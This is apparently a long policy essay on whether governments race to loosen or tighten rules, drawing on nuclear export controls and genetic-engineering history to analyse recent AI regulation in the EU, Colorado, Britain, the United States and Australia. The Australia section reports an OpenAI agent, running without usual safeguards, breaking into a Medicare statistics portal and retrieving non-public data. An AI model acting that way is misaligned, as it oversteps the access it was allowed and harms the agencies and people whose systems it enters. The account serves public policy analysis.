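The political scientist David Vogel calls the tendency of strict markets to raise standards elsewhere the "California effect". Vogel and Kagan (2002), in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, contrast it with the "Delaware effect". American companies can incorporate in one state and do business in all the others, so states competed for incorporation fees by relaxing their rules on company charters, and Delaware won. Exporters, however, must meet a strict market's standards wherever they are based. Once they have paid to do so, they may lobby for the same standards at home, as in the *de jure* Brussels effect.

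Vogel and Kagan list four conditions that make the California effect more likely:

- The rules apply to a product, and not to the way a company makes it.
- The strict country's market is large compared with the other country's.
- Changing the rules costs the exporting country little compared with the market access it gains.
- The exporting country's main foreign market is much stricter than it is.

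The third condition failed when the EU banned beef from cattle treated with hormones. The United States kept its own rules and lost an important market.

AI rules differ most on the first condition. Some govern the product, such as labels on synthetic images, while others govern how the developer works, such as security around a model's weights. Fritz Scharpf, one of the researchers Vogel and Kagan discuss, observed that buyers cannot tell by looking at steel whether it was produced cleanly. A customer likewise cannot tell from a chatbot's answers how well its developer guards the weights. A government can still make such practices a condition of sale, as the EU did with fur from animals caught in leg-hold traps. Rules on models that developers use only internally are the most exposed to loosening, because a foreign government has no sale to attach conditions to.

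Research on environmental rules has found little sign of a race to the bottom. The studies that Vogel and Kagan review found that these rules had little effect on where companies located, partly because compliance was fairly cheap. Urban air quality improved in China, Brazil, Mexico and the United States during decades of freer trade and investment. To explain why races are rare, Debora Spar and David Yoffie argue that companies are most likely to drive governments to weaken rules when their products or main inputs are much the same everywhere, countries differ greatly, and moving is cheap. AI companies can serve customers from almost anywhere, but they cannot easily move a data centre or a large group of researchers.

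Competition can still weaken rules when no company relocates. Governments may adopt weaker protections than their citizens want because they fear losing business, even if the fear is unfounded. Vogel and Kagan discuss this as a "political drag effect". It is hard to measure because nobody knows how strict the rules would otherwise have been.

The evidence for upward pressure is mixed. *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?* examines car emissions, the original example in *Trading Up*, and finds qualified support for the effect. Developing countries that export cars and parts to stricter markets tend to have stricter standards themselves. Greenhill and co-authors link a country's labour rights to those of its trading partners, not to how much it trades overall. But *Is there a 'California effect' in US environmental policymaking?* (Fredriksson and Millimet, 2002) examined the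 cost of American states' pollution controls between 1977 and 1994 and found at best a minor role for California.

Governments can also stop a downward spiral by agreement. Bank regulators did so with common requirements for the capital banks must hold. A few countries could benefit from adopting the requirements without the rest, and the benefits grew as others joined. European governments failed to agree on a common tax on interest payments, which would have needed many participants to work and left the holdouts no worse off.

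### Nuclear exporters and the price of a sale

American officials worried in 1960 that Moscow would offer India a power reactor without safeguards. According to the progress report that Lay circulated, the United States "must re-assess its safeguards position" if it could not get support for the IAEA's system and a common position among suppliers. As in an assurance game, American policy depended on what other suppliers did. The Soviet sale did not happen, and India bought two American reactors under a 1963 agreement that included safeguards.

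Competition was stronger by the 1970s. In June 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with technology for enriching uranium and for extracting plutonium from used fuel. Both processes can produce material for bombs, and the United States would not sell Brazil the technology for either. The package therefore gave West German companies an advantage over American ones. West Germany competed by offering more dangerous technology, but it still insisted on IAEA inspections.

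The main supplier governments had begun private talks in London a few weeks before the Brazilian deal, mainly because of India's 1974 nuclear test. The deal made the talks more urgent. In 1978 the group, by then fifteen governments, published common export guidelines. Members would require safeguards and physical protection for what they sold, and would show restraint in selling enrichment and plutonium technology. France and West Germany also announced that they would stop exporting plants for extracting plutonium, although West Germany kept its contract with Brazil.

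No court could enforce these guidelines, so they depended on a few suppliers, each of which could see most of the others' large sales and had its own reasons to oppose the spread of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union, the rival that had worried American officials in 1960, was a founding member. The agreement was also incomplete, since the group did not make inspection of all a buyer's nuclear facilities a general condition of supply until 1992.

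### Genetic engineering: less danger or more competition?

Britain and the United States wrote their first rules on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, within months of each other. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines for the research it funded in June 1976. By the end of that year, Britain had set up an advisory group to review experiments. Both systems required more secure laboratories for work that seemed more dangerous, and both countries began to relax their rules substantially at the end of the decade.

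The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* (1994) that competition was a major cause of the relaxation. Scientists did not want to fall behind foreign laboratories, and companies and governments wanted a share of a promising industry. Easier rules in one country became an argument for easier rules in the other. Wright also thinks the scientific reassurance covered less than the people citing it suggested. At a 1977 meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, experts concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. This finding did not settle the danger to laboratory workers or the danger from other organisms.

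The rival explanation is that regulators learned the danger was smaller than they had feared. Also in 1977, biologists discovered that animal genes often contain interruptions that bacteria cannot process, so bacteria were less likely to make an animal protein by accident. Later mouse experiments found that a virus's DNA was generally far less infectious inside bacteria than the virus itself. Meanwhile, laboratories ran more and more experiments, and none was known to have caused an epidemic.

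The timing does not show whether the rules were relaxed because of reassuring evidence or because of competition, since some of the evidence came before the first major relaxation and some came after. The good safety record of later decades supports the decision but cannot have caused it. The evidence probably made relaxation defensible, and competition probably made it faster and broader.

Research did cross a border because of the rules, but the researchers moved to comply with them rather than to escape them, as a race to the bottom would suggest. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to clone the human insulin gene took its work to a British military laboratory at Porton Down because it needed the high-security facilities that the American guidelines required.

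### Four reasons to loosen an AI rule

Nobody has offered comparable evidence that the AI systems covered by the EU's or Colorado's rules turned out to be safe. The EU and Colorado loosened those rules for other reasons.

| | Fear of losing companies or investment | Lobbying | Unready standards or authorities | Change of government or outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | Warnings about competitiveness from companies and Mario Draghi | Open letters from European companies; earlier American lobbying | The main official reason | American criticism |
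| Colorado's law | In the governor's own words | Heavy, from technology companies | Repeated failure to agree on amendments | Federal order and lawsuit |
| Britain's bill | In press reports citing unnamed sources | Hard to separate from the dispute over copyright | No law to implement | New American administration |
| American federal order | General claims about AI leadership | Industry support for lighter rules | Not a stated reason | A new president |

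### The EU's delay

European companies asked for a delay before the Commission proposed one. Start-ups and investors published an open letter in June 2025, according to Sifted. In July the heads of 46 companies and associations, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. They warned that unclear and overlapping rules could threaten Europe's competitiveness in AI. Until then, the lobbying had come mainly from large American companies, according to heise online's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*. The Commission declined to grant a general delay, as Agence Europe's *Despite appeal from industry, European Commission not opening door* reported at the time.

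In September Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, joined the campaign and advised pausing the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks" (Euronews, 2025). Two months later the Commission proposed postponing that stage.

Lawmakers gave a more practical reason for the delay. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they wrote that delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities threatened to raise compliance costs sharply. The first harmonised standard for high-risk systems did appear two months after the original deadline. *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), from the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, bases its case for delay on the missing standards, guidance and authorities, and treats changes to the law's content as a separate matter.

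The EU's choice of which duties to postpone also supports the official explanation. The July letter asked for a pause on some duties for general-purpose models as well, and those models are at the centre of the international race. The EU kept those duties, because developers already had a code of practice to follow, and postponed the ones that lacked standards. If fear of losing the race had been decisive, it would have made more sense to postpone the duties for general-purpose models instead.

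Competitiveness probably still affected the length of the delay. The Commission had proposed that the duties begin six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other tools were ready, according to Cuatrecasas. The final text sets fixed dates instead, which give companies certainty but prevent the duties from starting earlier if the standards are ready.

The same regulation permanently softened some duties. Companies must take measures to help their staff learn about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough. Lawmakers also simplified a registration requirement and moved machinery largely under its own safety law. The European Parliament approved the package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Raposo, who considers the AI Act too demanding, calls the changes more cosmetic than real in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and thinks the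 EU mainly bought time.

### Colorado's second thoughts

Colorado is the clearest case of a government loosening AI rules partly because it feared losing business. When Governor Jared Polis signed the original law in May 2024, he worried about its effect on the state's technology industry and about a patchwork of state laws, according to his statement in The Colorado Sun (2024). Technology companies had warned that the law could discourage entrepreneurs from starting or growing businesses in Colorado, according to The Sum & Substance's *“With reservations,” Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*.

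Colorado legislators first delayed the law's start from February to June 2026. They then adopted, almost word for word, a replacement drafted by a working group that Polis had set up in October 2025. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the replacement dropped the duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, along with the requirements for annual impact assessments and a risk-management programme. Companies must still tell people when they use AI in important decisions about jobs, health care or housing.

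Colorado also faced federal pressure. President Trump's December 2025 order criticised the state's law by name. The AI company xAI sued the state on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department filed a complaint on 24 April, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor’s enforcement blocked*. The working group's draft was ready in mid-March, so the lawsuits cannot explain its content, though they may have helped it pass. Polis already had doubts in 2024, when Joe Biden was president.

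McDermott notes that some consumer advocates objected as well as businesses, and the law's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, told CBS News that the original was "pretty aggressive". Polis nevertheless promoted the replacement on economic grounds, saying it would boost innovation and entrepreneurship.

Polis also supported a proposal in Congress to suspend state AI laws for ten years. A governor who fears losing companies to other states has good reason to want the same rule in every state. His office told the Reason Foundation that overriding state laws for several years would give Congress time to write national protections. But the proposal would have loosened rules in every state first and left strict national rules for later. Forty state attorneys general, including Colorado's, opposed it, according to the privacy group EPIC. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from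 a budget bill.

### Britain's missing bill and Washington's pressure

The evidence on Britain is thinner. The Guardian, relying on unnamed Labour sources, reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed their planned AI bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration and partly for fear of making Britain less attractive to AI companies. By June the government was planning a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which gave it another reason to wait. The present government's preference for international principles first is consistent with the assurance game, in which a government hesitates to be strict alone, but also with simply not wanting a bill.

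Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, so the election explains the timing of the US federal reversal. The reversal didn't require any company to threaten to leave, but Trump still gave a competitive reason for it, saying the old rules hindered American AI leadership.

The new administration then pressed American states and foreign governments to loosen their rules. It pressured the states with lawsuits and threats to withhold funding. Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation as restrictive and paralysing, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies. This pressure may have encouraged the EU to simplify its AI law, but the EU kept the duties that matter most to the leading American developers, those on general-purpose models.

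### Has any company left?

Palantir, a data-analysis company, comes closest to being an example of a company relocating because of AI rules. It announced in February 2026 that it had moved its headquarters from Denver to the Miami area. The Gazette's *Palantir is leaving Colorado, more will follow* (2026), an editor's column, linked the move to Colorado's AI law but noted that the company had given no official reason.

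The connection between Colorado's AI law and Palantir's headquarters move rests on the company's annual reports. In the latest, Palantir lists the law among its business risks, next to the EU's AI Act and laws in California, Utah and Texas, and warns that compliance could be costly. Public companies routinely publish long lists of such risks, and this passage does not mention the headquarters. Moving would also have done little to avoid the law, which covered companies doing business in Colorado wherever they were based.

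Palantir may have had other reasons to leave. The Colorado Sun (2026) describes local protests over the company's work for the federal immigration agency and reports that Polis learned of the move only when the company announced it. The new address was a co-working space, according to Bloomberg Law's *Palantir Decamps to Miami Co-Working Space in Surprise Move* (2026), so it is unclear how many jobs moved. Still, a well-publicized departure can alarm politicians whatever its cause, which is how the political drag effect would work. Palantir's departure came too late to start Colorado's revision, since the working group had already been meeting for months.

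Companies have held back AI products from Europe, but mainly because of laws other than the EU's AI Act. In 2024 Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones, citing the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Meta withheld a model that could process images over a dispute mostly about privacy rules. Neither case involved an AI Act duty that was already in force.

Companies may also decide not to open an office or start a business, and such decisions leave few traces. Choices about data centres are hard to interpret because companies also consider electricity, land and taxes. The available cases therefore cannot rule out an effect of AI rules on investment. They do show that companies have alternatives to leaving, since xAI took Colorado to court and the European companies wrote to the Commission.

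### New bans and a stronger AI Office

The regulation that postponed the EU's high-risk duties also introduced the ban on AI-generated sexual images. The ban covers systems built to produce such material. It also covers other systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce it, unless the provider has taken reasonable steps to prevent this. Users break the rule only if their purpose is to produce such material. For non-consensual images, the ban covers only realistic depictions, not cartoons.

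The Commission's original proposal contained no such ban. The Grok scandal broke in January 2026, while Parliament and the Council were considering it. Lawmakers justified adding the ban by citing the spread of "nudification" apps and the harm to women and children. They had little reason to fear losing investment, because few companies would defend such a product and a provider that still serves Europe cannot escape the ban by moving abroad. The rule thus meets two of Vogel and Kagan's conditions, because it applies to a product and compliance costs little compared with the value of access to the European market.

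The regulation also gave the AI Office more to supervise. The office already had sole responsibility for an AI system if the same company made both the system and the general-purpose model underneath. It now also has sole responsibility, with some exceptions, if the system and model come from different companies in the same corporate group. The office also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The stated aim was consistency, but the change also gives member states less opportunity to attract large technology companies through lenient supervision, because they no longer supervise those systems.

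### California and New York

California passed the first American law on the safety frameworks of leading AI developers, even though many of them are based there and it had more to lose than almost any other government. If governments were simply racing to the bottom, California would have been unlikely to act first.

Competition may have limited how strict the law could be. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the tougher bill in 2024, he noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But his main objection was that the bill singled out large models regardless of how people used them. Anthropic endorsed the milder 2025 law before the legislature's final vote. This fits Vogel's account of companies supporting rules they already meet, since such rules prevent rivals from doing less.

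New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, even though Trump had signed an order against state AI laws earlier that month. But her amendments had brought the act close to California's law, so this looks more like imitation than a race to the top.

### China, South Korea and a federal exception

China added labelling requirements in 2025 and then safeguards for AI companions, while its companies were competing hard with American ones. These rules put Chinese developers at little disadvantage at home, because the leading American chatbots are not on sale in mainland China and every provider that serves the public there faces the same requirements. Beijing also wants to control information, which gives it a reason to regulate that has nothing to do with attracting investment.

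South Korea both tightened and loosened its rules. It brought its AI Basic Act into force on schedule in January 2026 but suspended fines at first, so companies had time to adjust while the duties applied. The EU also gave companies time, but it did so by delaying the high-risk duties themselves.

The American federal government tightened one rule while trying to remove others. In May 2025 Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images without consent. Three days later, the House of Representatives passed the budget bill that contained the proposed suspension of state AI laws. The subject of the rules explains this difference better than the party in power, which was the same in both cases. The Act protected recognisable victims and threatened few business plans, whereas state AI laws could affect companies in every industry.

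The EU similarly banned a product that few companies would defend, but postponed duties that require many businesses to set up costly quality management systems. None of these governments seems to have tightened its rules to win business from another. They responded to scandals and domestic demands, and tightened rules most where companies had little to lose.

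## What happens when one government retreats or cannot reach the developers

When several governments regulate AI, one government's rules can make up for the loss of another's. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the federal reporting duties on frontier developers. EU and state rules have since filled most of the gap, but none of them applied when he revoked the duties. Governments outside the United States have also found that they may not get access to American models, or even learn of an accident, unless the companies or the US government cooperate.

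### Why duplication can be useful

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau defended having two agencies do the same job, which reformers of public administration usually treated as waste. Engineers duplicate important parts so that a machine keeps working when one breaks. Landau argued that government agencies break down too, so some overlap makes the whole system more reliable. This works only if the agencies fail independently and each can do the job alone.

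Suppose four jurisdictions regulate frontier developers, and each set of rules has a 40% chance of lapsing within ten years. If they lapse independently, the chance that all four lapse is 0.4<sup>4</sup>, or 2.6%. But if only two of the governments can make frontier developers comply, the chance that no effective rules remain is 0.4<sup>2</sup>, or 16%.

The risk is higher if one event, such as a tariff threat from a powerful government, can end several sets of rules at once. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an event that ends them all, and that otherwise each has a 25% chance of lapsing independently. Each set still has a 40% chance of lapsing overall, but the chance of losing both effective sets rises from 16% to 25%.

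| How the rules lapse | One effective set of rules | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 40% | 16% | 2.6% |
| With a 20% chance of an event that ends them all | 40% | 25% | 20% |
| Always together | 40% | 40% | 40% |

In the middle row, going from two sets of rules to four reduces the risk only slightly, because most of the remaining risk comes from the shared event. Reliable backup therefore depends on the sets of rules having different weaknesses, as well as on how many sets there are.

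Duplication can also make people careless. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper on protecting nuclear sites, that each guard force may do less if it expects another to respond. A parliament might similarly skip its own AI law because the EU has one, and later find that the EU's law does not protect its residents.

### What ended on 20 January 2025

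President Biden's order used a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Developers had to report large training runs and test results, and describe how they protected their models' weights. Companies with very large computing clusters had to tell the government where the clusters were.

| Duty or practice | Under Biden's order | Early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a government about very large training runs | Required | Required by the EU for models offered there |
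| Giving a government the results of safety tests | Required | Partly required by the EU; partly voluntary in the United States |
| Describing the protection of model weights | Required | Part of the safety frameworks in the EU and California |
| Reporting the location of large computing clusters | Required | No close replacement |
| Letting the American institute test models | Voluntary | Voluntary, with more companies taking part |
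| Publishing a safety framework | Voluntary | Required by California |
| Reporting serious incidents | Not required | Required by the EU and California |

American developers now have more safety duties than they did under Biden, though they owe them to governments other than the federal one. But the EU's duties for general-purpose models began more than six months after Trump revoked Biden's order, and the AI Office could not impose fines for another year. California's law did not take effect until 1 January 2026, so for more than eleven months no authority could penalise an American company for breaking a rule written specifically for frontier models.

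The immediate loss was smaller than that gap suggests, because part of what Trump ended had hardly begun. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent system of quarterly reports in September 2024 but never finished the rule.

Only the EU's law was a backup in Landau's sense, because the EU passed it before the American reversal. California's governor signed SB 53 eight months after the reversal, so that law was more like a repair. California could make it because the state didn't need Washington's permission to legislate.

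Congress could take that freedom away. The proposed ten-year suspension of state AI laws would have blocked California and New York together, so the two states count as less than two independent backups. The EU is more independent of Washington, which can threaten it with tariffs but cannot repeal its laws. Even so, American pressure reached Brussels, Colorado and London in the same period, so it is too optimistic to assume that any of these governments would lapse independently of one another.

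### What existing powers supplied

The federal government also kept its general laws. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (October 2026).

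The FTC is using its long-standing power to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. A company that breaks a public promise about safety may have deceived its customers, so the frameworks that California makes developers publish could also give the FTC promises to check. But this power mostly applies after something has gone wrong, and it does not give the FTC a general right to see a model before release. The FTC is also a weak backup if policy in Washington changes, because the president appoints its members. Trump dismissed two of them in March 2025.

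In September 2026 Trump also asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The administration had not explained how it would monitor compliance.

### An institute with three names

The American AI Safety Institute continued after the reversal, but its task changed. In 2024 its parent agency, NIST, described the institute's purpose as advancing the science of AI safety and addressing the risks of advanced systems. The institute's first director had also wanted it to work on marking synthetic content.

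When the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025). The centre would still test for dangers in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by other governments. An institute set up to study risks would therefore also argue against some of the foreign rules that might serve as a backup to American oversight.

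By October 2026 the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes a cable that extended the new term to diplomats' emails, speeches and official titles. Little else seems to have changed. The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely match those announced in 2025 and include studying Chinese and other "adversary" systems for hidden backdoors.

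The institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google Microsoft and xAI*. It had also renegotiated the two older agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

In other respects CAISI has become weaker. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration hired and dismissed one director within days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. By August members of Congress were asking why it had stopped publishing reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. It still publishes general guidance, and NIST is taking comments until February 2027 on a CAISI draft about measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model helps people do something they otherwise could not.

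The White House has also drawn the institute closer. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), relaying a report by The Information, describes a plan to move three senior officials there. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress the institute's findings, while others hope the connection will bring it money and influence. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which has happened unless the institute starts publishing its reports on particular models.

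Congress could make the institute more secure by establishing it in law. A House committee advanced a bill to do this in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill has not passed when the new Congress meets in January 2027, it will have to be reintroduced. Without a statute, a commerce secretary can redirect the institute by announcement, as Lutnick did.

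### Seventeen days without British access

In 2026 the federal government began to intervene again, this time in who could use a model rather than in what its developer had to report. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The administration had also blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

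Britain learned how much its testing depended on Washington in September, when the White House's cyber office asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the British institute until American agencies had tested them. Anthropic had already kept its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, saying that only some American organisations could use it. An American official told Politico that the aim was to secure American systems first, and defended the policy on the grounds that "they're American companies".

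The British institute had no power to compel access, so it had to wait. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days before access returned. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report of the reversal, 17 days after Politico first reported the request. The interruption may have lasted longer, because Anthropic had held its model back before Politico's story appeared.

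Britain's institute lost access to a new model despite having about eight times the budget of its American counterpart, and more money would not have solved the problem. A British law that made testing a condition of selling a model in Britain would help if a developer preferred not to cooperate. It would help much less if the American government prohibited the developer from sharing the model, because the developer would then have to break one country's law or stay out of Britain.

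### How long Australia waited

Australia had less warning still. On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, running inside the company without the usual safeguards, was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents tabled in parliament:

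1. By 12 August, OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach, after reviewing billions of past agent runs.
2. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public address for cybersecurity tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Nobody there noticed the message until the next afternoon.
3. On 15 September, the agency's security team confirmed that the portal was vulnerable.
4. The prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

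OpenAI emailed Australia about the breach 83 days after it happened. The company took up to 54 days to record the breach and at least 29 more to send the email. The prime minister's office heard 92 days after the breach. A legal deadline for notification could have shortened the delay between recording the breach and sending the email, but it would have done little about the time before the company knew or the slow handling in Canberra.

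OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". Neither the EU's code nor California's law obliges a developer to notify Australia, so they were no substitute for an Australian rule. Even if the breach had counted as an incident under either one, OpenAI would have reported it to officials in Brussels or Sacramento.

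In November the Australian government announced plans for a dedicated regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the regulator could impose large penalties on companies that fail to tell the government quickly about a cybersecurity incident or that refuse independent checks of their models by the AI Safety Institute. A government review also suggested making it a crime to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent one's own AI model from causing harm. The government expects to legislate in 2027.

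### What a market can demand

Australia has few frontier developers, since most are in the United States and China, but it has customers for their products. Suppose a developer makes an annual profit of $200 million in a small market and $4 billion in a large one. A duty to report incidents costs it $10 million a year, so it complies in both. A duty to rebuild its security costs $500 million a year, and the work cannot be confined to one country. The developer would leave the small market rather than comply, but it would comply if the large market imposed the same duty.

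This suggests that Australia can probably obtain prompt notification by itself, since providing it costs developers little. The EU, or several smaller countries acting together, could more realistically make expensive demands. But even a large market's threats are not always believable. If European hospitals and businesses depend on an American model, the Commission may hesitate to enforce a rule that could make its developer withdraw.

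Market access also gives governments little leverage over developers of models with downloadable weights. These developers may earn little in the countries where people use their models, and so have little to lose there. Anyone with suitable computers can run a copy, whatever happens to the rules in the country where the developer trained the model. A government can still regulate companies that offer the model as a service on its territory, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

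For testing, however, downloadable weights are an advantage. The American institute assessed GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026, without needing the kind of access agreement it has with American developers. Britain's institute could likewise test such a model without asking Beijing or Washington. It could do so only after release, when it could still warn users but would be too late to keep the model off the internet.

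Whether other governments' rules can fill the gap therefore depends on the developer. An American company that sells in Europe must still follow EU and US state rules if federal ones lapse. A Chinese company that gives its model weights away and sells mostly at home is subject mainly to Chinese rules, and if China relaxed them, few other governments would have much power over the company.

### When one country had both the technology and the rules

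The United States did not face this problem of reach in 1946. That year's Atomic Energy Act, which was far more restrictive than any AI law, gave the Atomic Energy Commission a monopoly at home. It also prevented people from moving the work abroad by making it illegal to take part, even indirectly, in producing fissionable material outside the United States.

No other country's laws could have replaced American nuclear rules. If Congress had repealed the Atomic Energy Act, the laws of Canada, Britain or France could not have bound a nuclear plant in Tennessee, because its operators did not depend on sales in those countries. In 2025, by contrast, the EU could keep its legal obligations on American AI developers because they wanted European customers.

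Concentrating technology and rules in one country also left its allies exposed. British and Canadian scientists had worked on the wartime bomb project, and Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in 1944 that collaboration should continue after the war. The 1946 Act cut both allies off from most American nuclear information, although Congress was not acting out of hostility to them and most of its members did not know about the agreement they were breaking.

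Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own bomb, and tested it in 1952. Canada's wartime research had centred on reactors using heavy water and natural uranium. It started up a large reactor of this kind in July 1947 and later based its power stations on the same approach. Congress relaxed the rules in 1954, but Britain did not regain broad access to American weapons information until 1958, twelve years after the Act.

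The 2026 cut-off was far shorter, partly because it rested on a White House request that officials could drop without a vote. They could repeat the request just as easily, and Britain would then have fewer ways to respond than it did in 1947, when it had scientists who had helped build the American bomb. It could test downloadable models instead, but those tests would not reveal what Anthropic's or OpenAI's newest unreleased model can do.
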